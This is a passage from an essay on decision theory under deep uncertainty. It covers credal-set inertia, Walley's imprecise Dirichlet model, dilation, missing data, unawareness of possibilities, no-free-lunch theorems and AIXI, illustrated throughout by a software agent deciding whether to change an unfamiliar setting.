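Vallinder shows that throwing out absurdly dogmatic distributions isn't enough to avoid the trouble when the agent is learning about a proportion. In his example, the agent sees a coin of unknown bias land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Anyone would conclude that the coin is close to fair. But if the agent's set contains every prior over the possible biases, its probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1.

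Suppose we therefore require every prior to start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and to give every interval of possible biases some probability. Vallinder proves that the range after the tosses still includes everything between 0.1 and 0.9, because the set contains priors that start near either end of that range and barely change in response to the tosses. Beta distributions, a common family of priors, treat the agent's initial opinion as a number of imaginary earlier tosses. A prior with 5,100 imaginary heads and 900 imaginary tails starts at 0.85, and 1,000 real tosses bring it down only to 0.8. For any sample, however large, the set contains a prior with enough imaginary tosses to outweigh it.

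The philosopher James Joyce, who defends credal sets, accepts inertia in this case. In his view, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change their opinion. This is hard to fault as a description of complete ignorance. Vallinder objects that Joyce can't confine the problem to strange coins. Joyce wants a credal set to contain every distribution compatible with the agent's evidence. An agent with no evidence can rule out almost no distributions, so it starts with a range of 0 to 1 for every claim that logic leaves open. It keeps that range until its evidence logically entails the claim or its negation, so someone who had seen the sun rise every day for years would still have no view about whether it will rise tomorrow.

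That is a strong argument against including every compatible distribution, but, as Vallinder says, not against credal sets as such, because an agent can leave some distributions out. However, the evidence doesn't determine which ones, so the choice goes beyond the evidence, which was the complaint against a single prior. Vallinder answers that a set may still go less far beyond the evidence than a single prior does, and that how far to go is partly a matter of taste.

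Another approach changes the updating rule so that the agent discards distributions that made the evidence too improbable. Suppose the cosmetic note had a probability of 0.8 if the setting was safe and 0.2 if it was harmful, and the agent discards every distribution that gave the note a probability below 0.3. That removes starting values of p below 1/6, and the vacuous range becomes 0.44 to 1. The agent has learned something, but only because somebody set the threshold at 0.3. Vallinder adds that under such a rule the order of two pieces of evidence can affect the result, and that the agent may end up with no distributions at all.

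Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, looks for a solution in constraints on the set as a whole. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) treats inertia as a defect of the standard model and adds a further level, so that an observation can favour some distributions in the set over others. All of these proposals give the agent a reason to take some distributions less seriously than others after seeing the data, which the vacuous set alone does not provide.

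### Near-ignorance

To learn, the agent has to limit the total number of imaginary heads and tails in each beta distribution in its set. Vallinder suggests that keeping the ratio of heads to tails within fixed limits would be enough, but this doesn't limit the total, since 5,100 heads to 900 tails is the same ratio as 17 to 3.

The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model does exactly that. Each prior in the set treats the agent's initial opinion as worth the same number of imaginary observations, s, and the priors differ only in how they divide those observations among the possible outcomes. After k safe cases in n, the probability that the next case is safe ranges from

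k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s).

The lower figure comes from counting all the imaginary cases as harmful, and the upper one from counting them all as safe. Walley suggests a value of s between 1 and 2, according to Hutter (2009, *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*). With no data, the range is 0/s to s/s, or 0 to 1, as it is under complete ignorance, but here it narrows as data arrive.

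The table uses s = 2 and compares the result with Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which follows from the single prior that treats every long-run proportion as equally likely.

| Records of similar settings | Range with s = 2 | Rule of succession | Best option across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | undecided |
| 1 safe, 1 harmful | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | ask |
| 9 safe, 1 harmful | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.83 | ask |
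| 90 safe, 10 harmful | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.89 | ask |
| 199 safe, none harmful | 0.990 to 1 | 0.995 | change |

Two mixed observations are enough to settle the choice. They leave Laplace's figure at 0.50 but halve the width of the range, so the width reflects what Keynes called the weight of evidence.

Walley's model also avoids the old problem that predictions can depend on how the agent lists the possibilities. If the agent divides "harmful" into ten kinds and again treats all long-run proportions as equally likely, nine safe cases out of ten give "safe" a probability of only 10/21, or 0.48, instead of 0.83. With Walley's model, the range is 0.75 to 0.92 however many kinds of harm the agent lists. Walley designed the model to have this property. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, he considers a bag of marbles whose colours we can't list in advance, and argues that our predictions shouldn't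 depend on the list we use.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007) argue in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that the near-ignorant agent is completely ignorant about the next outcome but not about the underlying chances, because it has assumed a particular class of priors. The effect of this assumption is clear when we ask about two future cases instead of one. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the next two settings will turn out alike, both safe or both harmful. An agent that allowed every prior would have to accept that they might be no more likely to match than two tosses of a fair coin. The near-ignorant agent can learn from records because it is already fairly confident that cases resemble one another, even though it has no idea which way the next one will go.

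The value of s sets how quickly the agent learns, and the data don't determine it. Changing the setting becomes best across the whole range after 199 safe cases in a row if s = 2, but only after 991 if s = 10. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports the same difficulty in engineering and concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast when a type of event has never occurred. This is a serious weakness for decisions about rare disasters, where the only evidence may be that none has happened so far.

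Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is no problem for a large class of credal sets. The imprecise Dirichlet model supports the claim that a very wide set can still allow learning, at least if the agent can trust what it sees.

### Observations that may be wrong

So far, the agent has known for certain whether each earlier change was safe. In practice, it would usually rely on a monitoring tool or an incident report, and these are sometimes wrong. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, proved that even a tiny chance of error can bring inertia back.

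In their setting, the agent wants to predict a fact it can't observe directly, such as whether a patient is ill. It observes only a report, such as a test result, and knows how often the report is wrong. If every possible report could occur whether the patient was ill or healthy, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that the next patient is ill, after any number of tests. This holds however small the error rates are, so long as they aren't zero. A more general version of the theorem covers any near-ignorant set of priors. If a quantity's range was as wide as possible before the data, it stays that wide afterwards, provided that the likelihood (the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the underlying chances) is continuous and never zero.

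Walley's set includes priors that assign nearly all their probability to the hypothesis that every setting is safe. If observations are perfect, one harmful case refutes that hypothesis, and its probability falls to zero under each of these priors. But if the monitoring tool is wrong once in 1,000 times, a report of harm might be an error. Suppose an agent starts with odds of a billion to one that all settings are safe rather than only half of them. A report of harm is about 500 times as likely if half are harmful, so one report lowers the odds to two million to one. A few more reports would change this agent's mind, but the set also contains priors with longer odds, and after any finite number of reports some of them still make it nearly certain that all settings are safe.

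The agent can learn again if some reports are beyond doubt. If the tool never reports harm for a safe setting, one report of harm brings the upper limit for "safe" below 1.

Piatti and colleagues considered working around the problem by predicting the next report instead of the next fact. If the agent takes the error rates into account, inertia returns. If it ignores them in the forecast and corrects for them afterwards, it can get an impossible probability. Suppose the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction and reports that all ten settings it checked are safe. The model gives a probability between 0.83 and 1 that the next report will also be "safe", and correcting the upper figure for errors gives a probability of 1.125 that the next setting is safe.

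In practice, people who use the model pretend that their observations are perfect, and Piatti and colleagues admit that this has produced useful results. They call the conflict with their theorem an open problem. The likely explanation is that nobody who uses the model takes its most extreme priors seriously. In preliminary experiments, learning became possible once the set of priors excluded those within some small distance of certainty. So the theorem still allows an agent that knows little to learn from fallible evidence, but only if the agent first rules out some near-certainties. Piatti and colleagues see no principled way to decide which ones.

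### When evidence makes the range wider

Evidence can also turn a precise credence into a vague one, an effect called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Roger White's example, which uses a fair coin and is adapted here to the unfamiliar setting. A colleague who knows whether the setting is safe writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, using paint to hide which side is which. She then tosses the coin, and it lands with the word "safe" showing.

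Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. You now know that the coin shows heads if and only if the setting is safe, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in "safe". If your credence in "safe" ranges from 0 to 1, so does your credence in heads. Dilation also affects agents with partial information, since a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for "safe" carries over to heads in the same way.

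White thinks that this discredits credal sets. If the coin had shown "harmful", your range for heads would also have become 0 to 1. You knew beforehand that you would end up with that range whatever you saw, so it seems you should have had it already. Defenders reply that the two results are different sets of distributions, although they give the same range for heads. After seeing "safe", you think that heads goes with a safe setting, whereas after seeing "harmful", you think that it goes with a harmful one. It is also sensible to update each distribution in the set this way, since someone with a definite opinion about the setting would learn something about the coin.

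This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Suppose you can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. Before you look, the ticket is worth 50 cents, so you buy it. If you look first and follow maxmin expected utility, you refuse, because its lowest expected value is now zero. So you would pay up to 10 cents to avoid looking. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that an agent with a single prior never has a reason to pay to avoid evidence in a problem like this.

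Dilation also means that the width of an agent's range doesn't measure how much it knows. Your original 1/2 was precise because the coin was symmetric, not because you had collected a lot of data.

### Giving up on updating the vacuous set

Statisticians often learn from data without using a prior. Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results*, argues that having no prior means being unable to rule out any prior. On this view, ordinary Bayesian statistics, which uses one prior, is at one end of a scale. Frequentist statistics, which judges methods by how often they lead to errors, is at the other end, where every prior is allowed. Most real problems lie in between.

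For the "every prior" end, Martin proposes using the data and a model of how they arise to construct lower and upper probabilities directly, rather than applying Bayes' rule to the vacuous set. These probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that a true claim may receive an upper probability of 5 per cent or less in at most 5 per cent of samples, and likewise for every other percentage. Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*, shows how to construct them and interprets the p-value as a measure of how plausible a hypothesis is in light of the data.

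In the earlier example, nine of ten cases were safe. If exactly half of all such settings were safe, a result at least this far from an even split would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the claim that at most half are safe gets an upper probability of about 2 per cent. An agent that refuses to rule out any prior can therefore still draw a fairly strong conclusion from ten observations.

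However, the conclusion is a different kind of statement from an updated credence. Suppose that half the settings are safe in 999 programs out of 1,000, and that 90 per cent are safe in the remaining one. An agent that picks a program at random, tries ten settings and finds nine safe should still be about 96 per cent confident that it has one of the ordinary programs. The 2 per cent figure limits how often the method counts against a true claim. To work out how often the claim is true when the method counts against it, the agent also needs some information about the prior.

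Martin recommends using whatever prior information is available, however incomplete. He also shows that updating every distribution in the set satisfies his calibration requirement but gives weaker conclusions than necessary. The vacuous set is the extreme case, since it always gives the answer "between 0 and 1", which is never wrong but is uninformative.

### Gaps that more of the same data can't close

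In all the examples so far, the agent has had access to every case in its records. Suppose instead that it has outcomes for only 80 per cent of earlier changes, and that 70 per cent of those succeeded. What proportion of all the changes succeeded?

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain how to calculate limits on an overall success rate without assuming anything about the missing cases. If 80 per cent of cases are observed and 70 per cent of those succeed, the known successes are 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the total. The overall rate is therefore 56 per cent if all the missing cases failed and 76 per cent if they all succeeded. The width of this range always equals the share of cases that are missing, so a sample a thousand times as large, with the same share missing, would leave the range just as wide.

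These limits show that most changes succeeded and, if the new setting is like the old ones, that the agent should ask before changing it. They would not be enough if the decision depended on whether the success rate was above 65 per cent. When most of the data are missing, the limits may rule out almost nothing. Dominitz and Manski cite an American election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who did not respond, the poll shows only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent.

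An agent can narrow such a range only by finding a different kind of data, such as a follow-up study of the missing cases, or by making an assumption. The usual assumption is that the missing cases are like the observed ones, which would make the success rate exactly 70 per cent. This is convenient but often implausible, since people may be less likely to record a change that went wrong. A weaker assumption is that the success rate among the missing cases is within ten percentage points of the observed rate, which gives a range of 68 to 72 per cent. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

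The same gap appears whenever we ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. No record shows how an untouched setting would have behaved if someone had changed it. An ideal randomised experiment solves this problem for averages, because chance alone decides which cases get which treatment. In real experiments, however, some people drop out or don't follow instructions.

Dominitz and Manski use this to question expectations about artificial superintelligence. They think of intelligence mainly as the ability to work out which states are realistic without assuming more than one knows or ignoring credible information. They see no sign that current AI, which is based on machine learning, will do better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. They say that published machine-learning research mostly fills in missing values by assuming these resemble the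 observed ones, and they found none that uses weaker assumptions to calculate a range. They don't rule out that some new approach to AI will succeed, possibly one that no human can now imagine.

The logical part of this argument is sound. If two possible worlds would produce the same data, no agent, however intelligent, can tell them apart from those data alone. The forecast about AI has much weaker support. It relies on how researchers handle missing values when they build predictive models, not on tests of whether AI systems can spot a doubtful assumption or suggest a better one. People narrow these ranges by tracking down other records, designing follow-up studies and learning why the data are missing. A more capable system could be better at all three, though it would still need the new information.

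## Not knowing what the possibilities are

An agent with missing records can't tell how often each result occurred, but it knows which results to look for. An agent that is unaware of a possibility doesn't know to look for it. Suppose that changing the unfamiliar setting might do no immediate damage but disable a backup that another team needs next month, and that losing the backup would be twice as bad as anything in the agent's table. The colleague the agent asks hasn't heard of the backup either and would say the change is safe.

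| Option | Safe to change | Harmful to change | Disables the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change it | +10 | −100 | −200 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +9 | −1 | −201 |

Rules that use no probabilities don't protect an agent here, because they compare outcomes, and the agent can compare only the outcomes it has listed. The next table shows what each rule recommends with the original two states, with all three, and with all three when the colleague does know about the backup (so that asking yields −1 in the last column).

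| Rule | Two states | Third state, colleague unaware | Third state, colleague aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | leave | leave | leave |
| Minimax regret | ask | leave | ask |
| Laplace | ask | leave | ask |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | ask | leave | ask |

Only the maximin verdict stays the same throughout, and that is luck. The unforeseen possibility could instead have been that a certificate will expire tonight unless somebody changes the setting. Leaving the setting alone would then yield −200, and a maximin agent that knew this would ask.

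Even a dominance argument can fail when the agent has left out a state. Asking was better than tossing a coin between changing and leaving the setting in both of the original states, which seemed to rule out the coin whatever the agent believed. But in the third state the coin yields −100 on average and asking yields −201. If the agent thinks "safe" and "harmful" equally likely, a probability of about 2 per cent for the third state is enough to make leaving the setting alone better than asking.

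Overlooking an option is usually less dangerous. An agent that doesn't think of saving a copy of the old value misses a chance to do better, but the table's values for its other options are still correct.

### Why unawareness isn't extreme uncertainty

Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, distinguish unawareness from complete ignorance. Economists who replace a single probability distribution with a set of them still usually assume a complete list of states. However large the set is, it represents only uncertainty about which listed state will occur, so it leaves out surprises, which are states that weren't on the list. If the list contains only "safe" and "harmful", even the vacuous credal set, which contains every distribution over those two states, makes it certain that one of them is true.

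Complete ignorance about a claim also requires being able to think of it. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, imagines a member of an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo. It would be odd to say that this person suspends judgement about how far north the eastern grey kangaroo lives, because suspending judgement on a question requires having considered it.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, define unawareness more broadly, to include any possibility that an agent couldn't take into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The software agent has the concepts of a backup and another team, so it is aware of the third state in Elliott's sense but not in theirs. The broader definition suits decision theory, since overlooking a possibility can do as much damage when the agent forgot it as when the agent couldn't have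 imagined it. But the remedies differ, because a checklist or more thought may remind the agent of the backup, while nobody in 1850 could have put electrons on a checklist.

### "Something else"

The obvious repair is to add a column headed "something else", which decision theorists call a catch-all. Some philosophers think a rational agent always gives it a positive probability.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all that covers every possibility it has missed. To define one, the agent would need some idea of the full set of possibilities, so that it could subtract the ones on its list, but by assumption it can't describe that set. They accept a more modest "subjective" catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent suspects it may have left out, so an agent that doesn't suspect it has left anything out doesn't have one.

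A subjective catch-all needs a probability, which experience can help estimate. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to an unrecorded species. If 3 of the last 100 changes to settings had effects that nobody had listed, 0.03 is a reasonable starting estimate for the next change.

The value is harder. Suppose the agent divides the remaining 0.97 equally between "safe" and "harmful", and treats leaving the setting alone as worth 0 whatever happens. Let v be the value of asking if the truth turns out to be "something else". Asking is then worth

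0.97 × 4 + 0.03v,

which is above zero as long as v is above about −129. So the agent doesn't need an exact figure for v, just as it often didn't need one for p. But p had to lie between 0 and 1, so even under complete ignorance asking was worth between −1 and 9. The listed outcomes put no such limits on v. Any limit has to come from somewhere else, such as knowing how much damage this system could do at worst.

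### Fitting in a new possibility

Suppose the agent didn't include a catch-all. Before somebody mentioned the backup, it had a credence of 0.75 in "safe" and 0.25 in "harmful". What should its credences be now?

*Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, gives the best-known answer. On their view, the new state takes some probability from the old ones but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If "disables the backup" gets 0.2, the other two states share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.2. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which the agent rules out a state and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. If the agent later learns that the backup is unaffected, it returns to 0.75 and 0.25. Valenzuela-Stookey extends the theory to discoveries that also eliminate some of the old states.

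Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new state should get, but the choice depends on that probability. Before the discovery, asking was worth 6.5. Afterwards, asking is better than leaving only if the new state's probability is below about 0.03.

It can also be unclear which ratios to keep. Steele and Stefánsson quote an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, in which a fair ten pence coin is about to be tossed and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Your credence is 0.5 in each of heads, tails and a lion. Then you realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If heads stays as likely as tails, as it should with a fair coin, it must become more likely than a lion. If heads stays as likely as a lion, it must become less likely than tails. You could keep both ratios only by giving Stonehenge a probability of zero,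 and then there would be no point in adding it.

The same difficulty affects the setting. Until it heard about the backup, the agent had no reason to distinguish "safe" from "does no immediate damage". Suppose it now gives the new state a probability of 0.2. If it keeps the ratio of "safe" to "harmful", the probability of immediate damage falls to 0.2. If it instead keeps the ratio of "no immediate damage" to "harmful", that probability stays at 0.25.

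In Steele and Stefánsson's own counterexamples, the new possibilities are evidence about the old ones. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two of them are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This should make you less confident in the affair even relative to a third explanation, that they are just close friends, because you had been relying on there being no innocent explanation for the lie. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and hearing of special relativity changed the relative plausibility of the two answers.

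A defender of reverse Bayesianism can divide each case into two steps. First you become aware of the party, which leaves all the ratios intact, and then you learn something in the ordinary way, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to prompt the second step. Another weakness is that the two-step account can fit any change by assigning it to the second step, so reverse Bayesianism would no longer rule anything out.

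They conclude that no general rule governs how credences should change when awareness grows. The old ratios should hold when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones, but the agent has to judge when that is so. The new possibility is probably relevant in the case of the setting. An agent that discovers the setting affects another team's backup has learned that the setting's effects reach further than it thought, which also makes immediate damage more likely.

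### Expecting to be surprised

Steele and Stefánsson argue that we can plan for surprises even if no rule covers them once they have happened. Their main example is solar radiation management, one version of which would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Nobody has tried this on anything like the necessary scale, and its side effects are mostly unknown.

A policy-maker who would go ahead under every contingency on the list can consistently decide against it overall, because of the catch-all possibility that something unlisted happens. Suppose going ahead is better than abstaining by 20 on average across the listed contingencies, and the catch-all has a probability of 0.1. The listed contingencies then contribute 0.9 × 20 = 18 in favour of going ahead. Abstaining maximises expected utility if going ahead would be more than 180 worse than abstaining when something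 unlisted happens. The policy-maker can't describe what that would be, but may still have grounds for expecting it to be bad, for example that major new technologies have had disruptive unforeseen effects before.

This calculation shows that caution about the unknown is compatible with expected utility, but not that the caution is justified. A catch-all probability of 0.5 and a shortfall of 30 would explain the same decision. The method also requires some contingencies that the policy-maker can describe fully. If every item on the list might have an unnoticed side effect, there is no surprise-free case to use for comparison.

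Steele and Stefánsson do propose one constraint, which they call Awareness Reflection. If you expect to become more aware and to change in no other relevant way, your credence in a claim now should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each is. Say you have a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some other weather you can't think of. You expect that once you have thought of it, your credences in sun and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Both average 0.4, so you satisfy the constraint, even though you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism. Someone who violates the constraint can accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

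Under this constraint, an agent that expects to think worse of changing the setting once it learns what "something else" covers should already think worse of changing it. The constraint requires the agent's present and expected opinions to agree, but it doesn't determine what either opinion should be.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, are less confident that the usual methods are enough. In their model of games, each player believes a claim if it is true in every course of play that player considers possible. Grant and Quiggin prove that such players can never believe there are claims they are unaware of, so players can't deduce from their own picture of the game that something is missing from it.

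We can infer by induction that we are probably still unaware of some possibilities, because we have all come to recognise possibilities that had never occurred to us, and we see other people overlook things that we know about. Grant and Quiggin suggest that people can therefore reasonably adopt rules of thumb, such as ruling out actions that past experience suggests will have unforeseen consequences. They mention the precautionary principle in environmental regulation as a possible application.

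The inductive argument is convincing, but the rule of thumb is too broad. Almost any action can have unforeseen consequences, and so can doing nothing, as the expiring certificate shows. Comparative evidence would help the agent choose. If surprises followed 3 in 100 changes but only 1 in 1,000 decisions to leave a setting alone, that would count against changing it. If the rates were equal and the surprises about equally bad, the possibility of a surprise would not count against the change.

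### When the unknown looks worse for one option

*Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) presents a model that includes consequences the agent can't imagine and that may not exist. The model gives all of them the same utility, whichever option leads to them. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) drops this assumption because people expect different kinds of surprise from different actions. Somebody might expect pleasant surprises from introducing artificial intelligence into radiology and unpleasant ones from introducing it into warfare.

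An agent's choice can depend on whether an unlisted outcome is equally bad under every option. Suppose every option for the setting has a 3 per cent chance of an unlisted outcome worth −150. Asking has an expected value of −0.6 and leaving the setting alone has one of −4.5, so the agent asks. Now suppose the unlisted outcome is worth −150 after asking but 0 after leaving the setting alone. The expected value of asking is still −0.6, but that of leaving the setting alone rises to 0, so the agent leaves it alone.

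Vierø also shows why it is hard for an observer to detect such expectations. In her example, a person decides whether to get vaccinated, and the known consequences are being healthy and being sick. Adding one unknown consequence gives each action three possible consequences, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 states. If the person distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant surprises, each action has four possible consequences and there are 16 states. An observer can check whether an unlisted consequence occurred, but not whether the person finds it as unpleasant as expected.

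Two people could settle a bet on "something not on this list", but not one on "a nasty surprise", because only the person affected can judge whether it was nasty. This matters for Savage's approach, which infers credences from choices among options whose outcomes depend on the state. Vierø gives conditions under which we can still describe someone who distinguishes between unknowns as maximising expected utility, but an observer who assumes that all unknowns are alike may mistake that person's sensible choices for irrational ones.

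### Evidence from brain imaging

One brain-imaging experiment directly compared vague probabilities with unknown outcomes. A companion paper, *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, describes the lotteries. Participants could either take $3 or guess which type of card they would draw from a mixed deck of 100, receiving $10 if they were right and nothing if they were wrong.

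In the "risk" condition, participants knew how many cards of each type the deck held. In the "ambiguity" condition, they knew the types but not all the numbers. In the "ignorance" condition, the researchers might tell them that the deck held 20 Pokémon cards and 80 others of undisclosed types. Participants could then bet on a Pokémon card, on a suggested type that might not be in the deck, or on the catch-all "any other card".

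The researchers scanned 42 people and used data from 38 for this comparison. The left insula was more active under ambiguity than in the other conditions. Ignorance had this effect in the anterior cingulate cortex, the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex on both sides. Six further regions, mostly frontal, responded to both kinds of missing information but not to known odds. The extra activity in the insula came mostly from people who tolerated vague probabilities, and the extra activity under ignorance came mostly from people who disliked them.

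This is some evidence that people don't just turn unknown outcomes into vague probabilities and then proceed as usual. It has very little bearing on whether they should, because two good methods of doing the same sum might also use different parts of the brain. The participants also knew that their list of cards was incomplete and that they would receive $0, $3 or $10 whatever card came up, so the study involved neither an unsuspected possibility nor an unlisted payoff. According to *Ignorance and the brain*, a review chapter, imaging studies of decisions under uncertainty have left more questions unanswered than answered.

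### Whether this is the difference in kind

Missing possibilities make a stronger case for a difference in kind than missing probabilities do. A credal set can widen gradually from a single distribution to the vacuous set, and learning breaks down only near the vacuous set. But an outcome is either on the agent's list or not, and if it isn't, the agent will ignore it whatever probabilities it assigns to the listed states.

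Steele and Stefánsson think that even a catch-all differs from an ordinary vague description in degree rather than kind. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work, for example, may allow for "some unusual road incident" without specifying a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. They acknowledge that the reasons for the vagueness differ, since the commuter leaves out details that don't matter to the choice, while an agent with a catch-all suspects that it is missing details that do.

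This seems right about an agent that suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete. The probability and value of its catch-all are uncertain, but the agent can improve its estimates of both by keeping track of past surprises, so it has partial information, though of an unusually poor kind.

The argument doesn't carry over to an agent that suspects nothing, and the case for a difference in kind is strongest there. Such an agent can't tell its decision from an ordinary one. It may have 2,000 records, a precise probability of 0.95 that the change is safe and a colleague who agrees, and still do worse than an agent that has no records but allows for possibilities it hasn't thought of.

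## Artificial agents that learn in an environment they cannot model

So far the software agent has faced one setting at a time, with a table of payoffs drawn up by someone else. An agent that learns for itself may meet thousands of settings in systems nobody has described to it, and its designer has to decide how it will learn before it has seen any of them. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are the standard argument that an agent can't start with no assumptions and learn everything from experience.

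### Predicting the third bit

Suppose the agent meets three settings in a row, each either safe (1) or harmful (0). There are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111. The agent sees the first two bits and has to predict the third. It could predict that the third will be the same as the second, or the opposite.

| Seen so far | Sequences left | "Repeat" is right in | "Switch" is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
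| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Any rule for predicting the third bit from the first two is right for four of the eight three-bit sequences and wrong for the other four, because the first two bits always leave two possible sequences, which differ in the third. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of one half, the same as tossing a coin.

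Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a version in which the agent predicts all three bits, each after seeing the ones before it. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. Of the eight possible sequences, each rule makes no mistakes on one, one mistake on three, two on three and three on one. Wolpert took results like this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, which chooses the method that predicts best on data held back from training, would be no more justified than choosing the method that predicts worst.

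That conclusion depends on averaging evenly over the sequences, which is a strong assumption. It makes the third bit as likely to be 0 as 1 after two 1s, and with longer sequences the odds would still be even after a million 1s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who said that this describes a universe where learning is impossible. If we spread probability evenly over long-run proportions instead, we get Laplace's rule of succession, and two safe settings raise the probability that the next one is safe to 3/4. Both priors are even, one over sequences and the other over proportions, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to prefer either. The cube factory example had the same problem, but here the choice of prior determines whether the agent can learn at all.

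Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the real distribution of learning problems favours it. He also averaged over all possible distributions and found that the algorithms still tied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the second average is as questionable as the first, and that Wolpert gives no good reason to think the universe draws learning problems from a distribution at all. They seem right about this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert derives a formula showing that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely it matches the actual distribution of problems.

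A weaker result holds without the even average. For any rule that uses only the data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. For example, "repeat" fails on 010, where "switch" succeeds. Every learner of this kind therefore starts with a bias towards some situations and against others.

The bias can itself come from experience, as it seems to have done in evolution, but only if some earlier bias was already present. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with imaginary creatures that each compute a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. On the first three days, the creatures are tested on 4, 8 and 11, and only those that return the number they were given survive. If the original population contained every possible function equally often, the survivors' answers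 to a new number on day four are spread evenly over all 19 possibilities. One creature in 19 gets it right, exactly as if there had been no selection. Evolution works because simple chemistry made some functions far more common than others in the original population.

So the designer has to make some assumption and choose what kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald favour local ones. Many standard algorithms take a model of the problem as an input alongside the data, and can be proved to do well relative to whatever model the user supplies. That suits a user with partial information about the problem, but an agent meant to work in any environment needs a broader assumption.

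### AIXI and the preference for short programs

The broadest candidate is a preference for simplicity. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted mixture of all computer programs that gives shorter programs more weight. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting and named the resulting agent AIXI. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that this kind of bias toward simplicity lets an algorithm succeed in every interesting domain.

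At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a program could simulate. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment ν, then ν gets a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI follows the policy π that maximises the sum, over all environments, of

2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν),

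where V(π, ν) is the expected total of future rewards from following π in ν, with later rewards counting for less. This is expected utility maximisation with a prior that rules out no computable environment. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as an ideal against which to compare agents that computers can run.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but this matters little for prediction in the long run. If a 20-bit program translates one language into another, the switch adds at most 20 bits to any hypothesis, and the number of extra wrong predictions has a fixed limit however long the sequence is.

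Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as never changing an unfamiliar setting, they construct a language in which a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The prior still gives some weight to every other computable environment.

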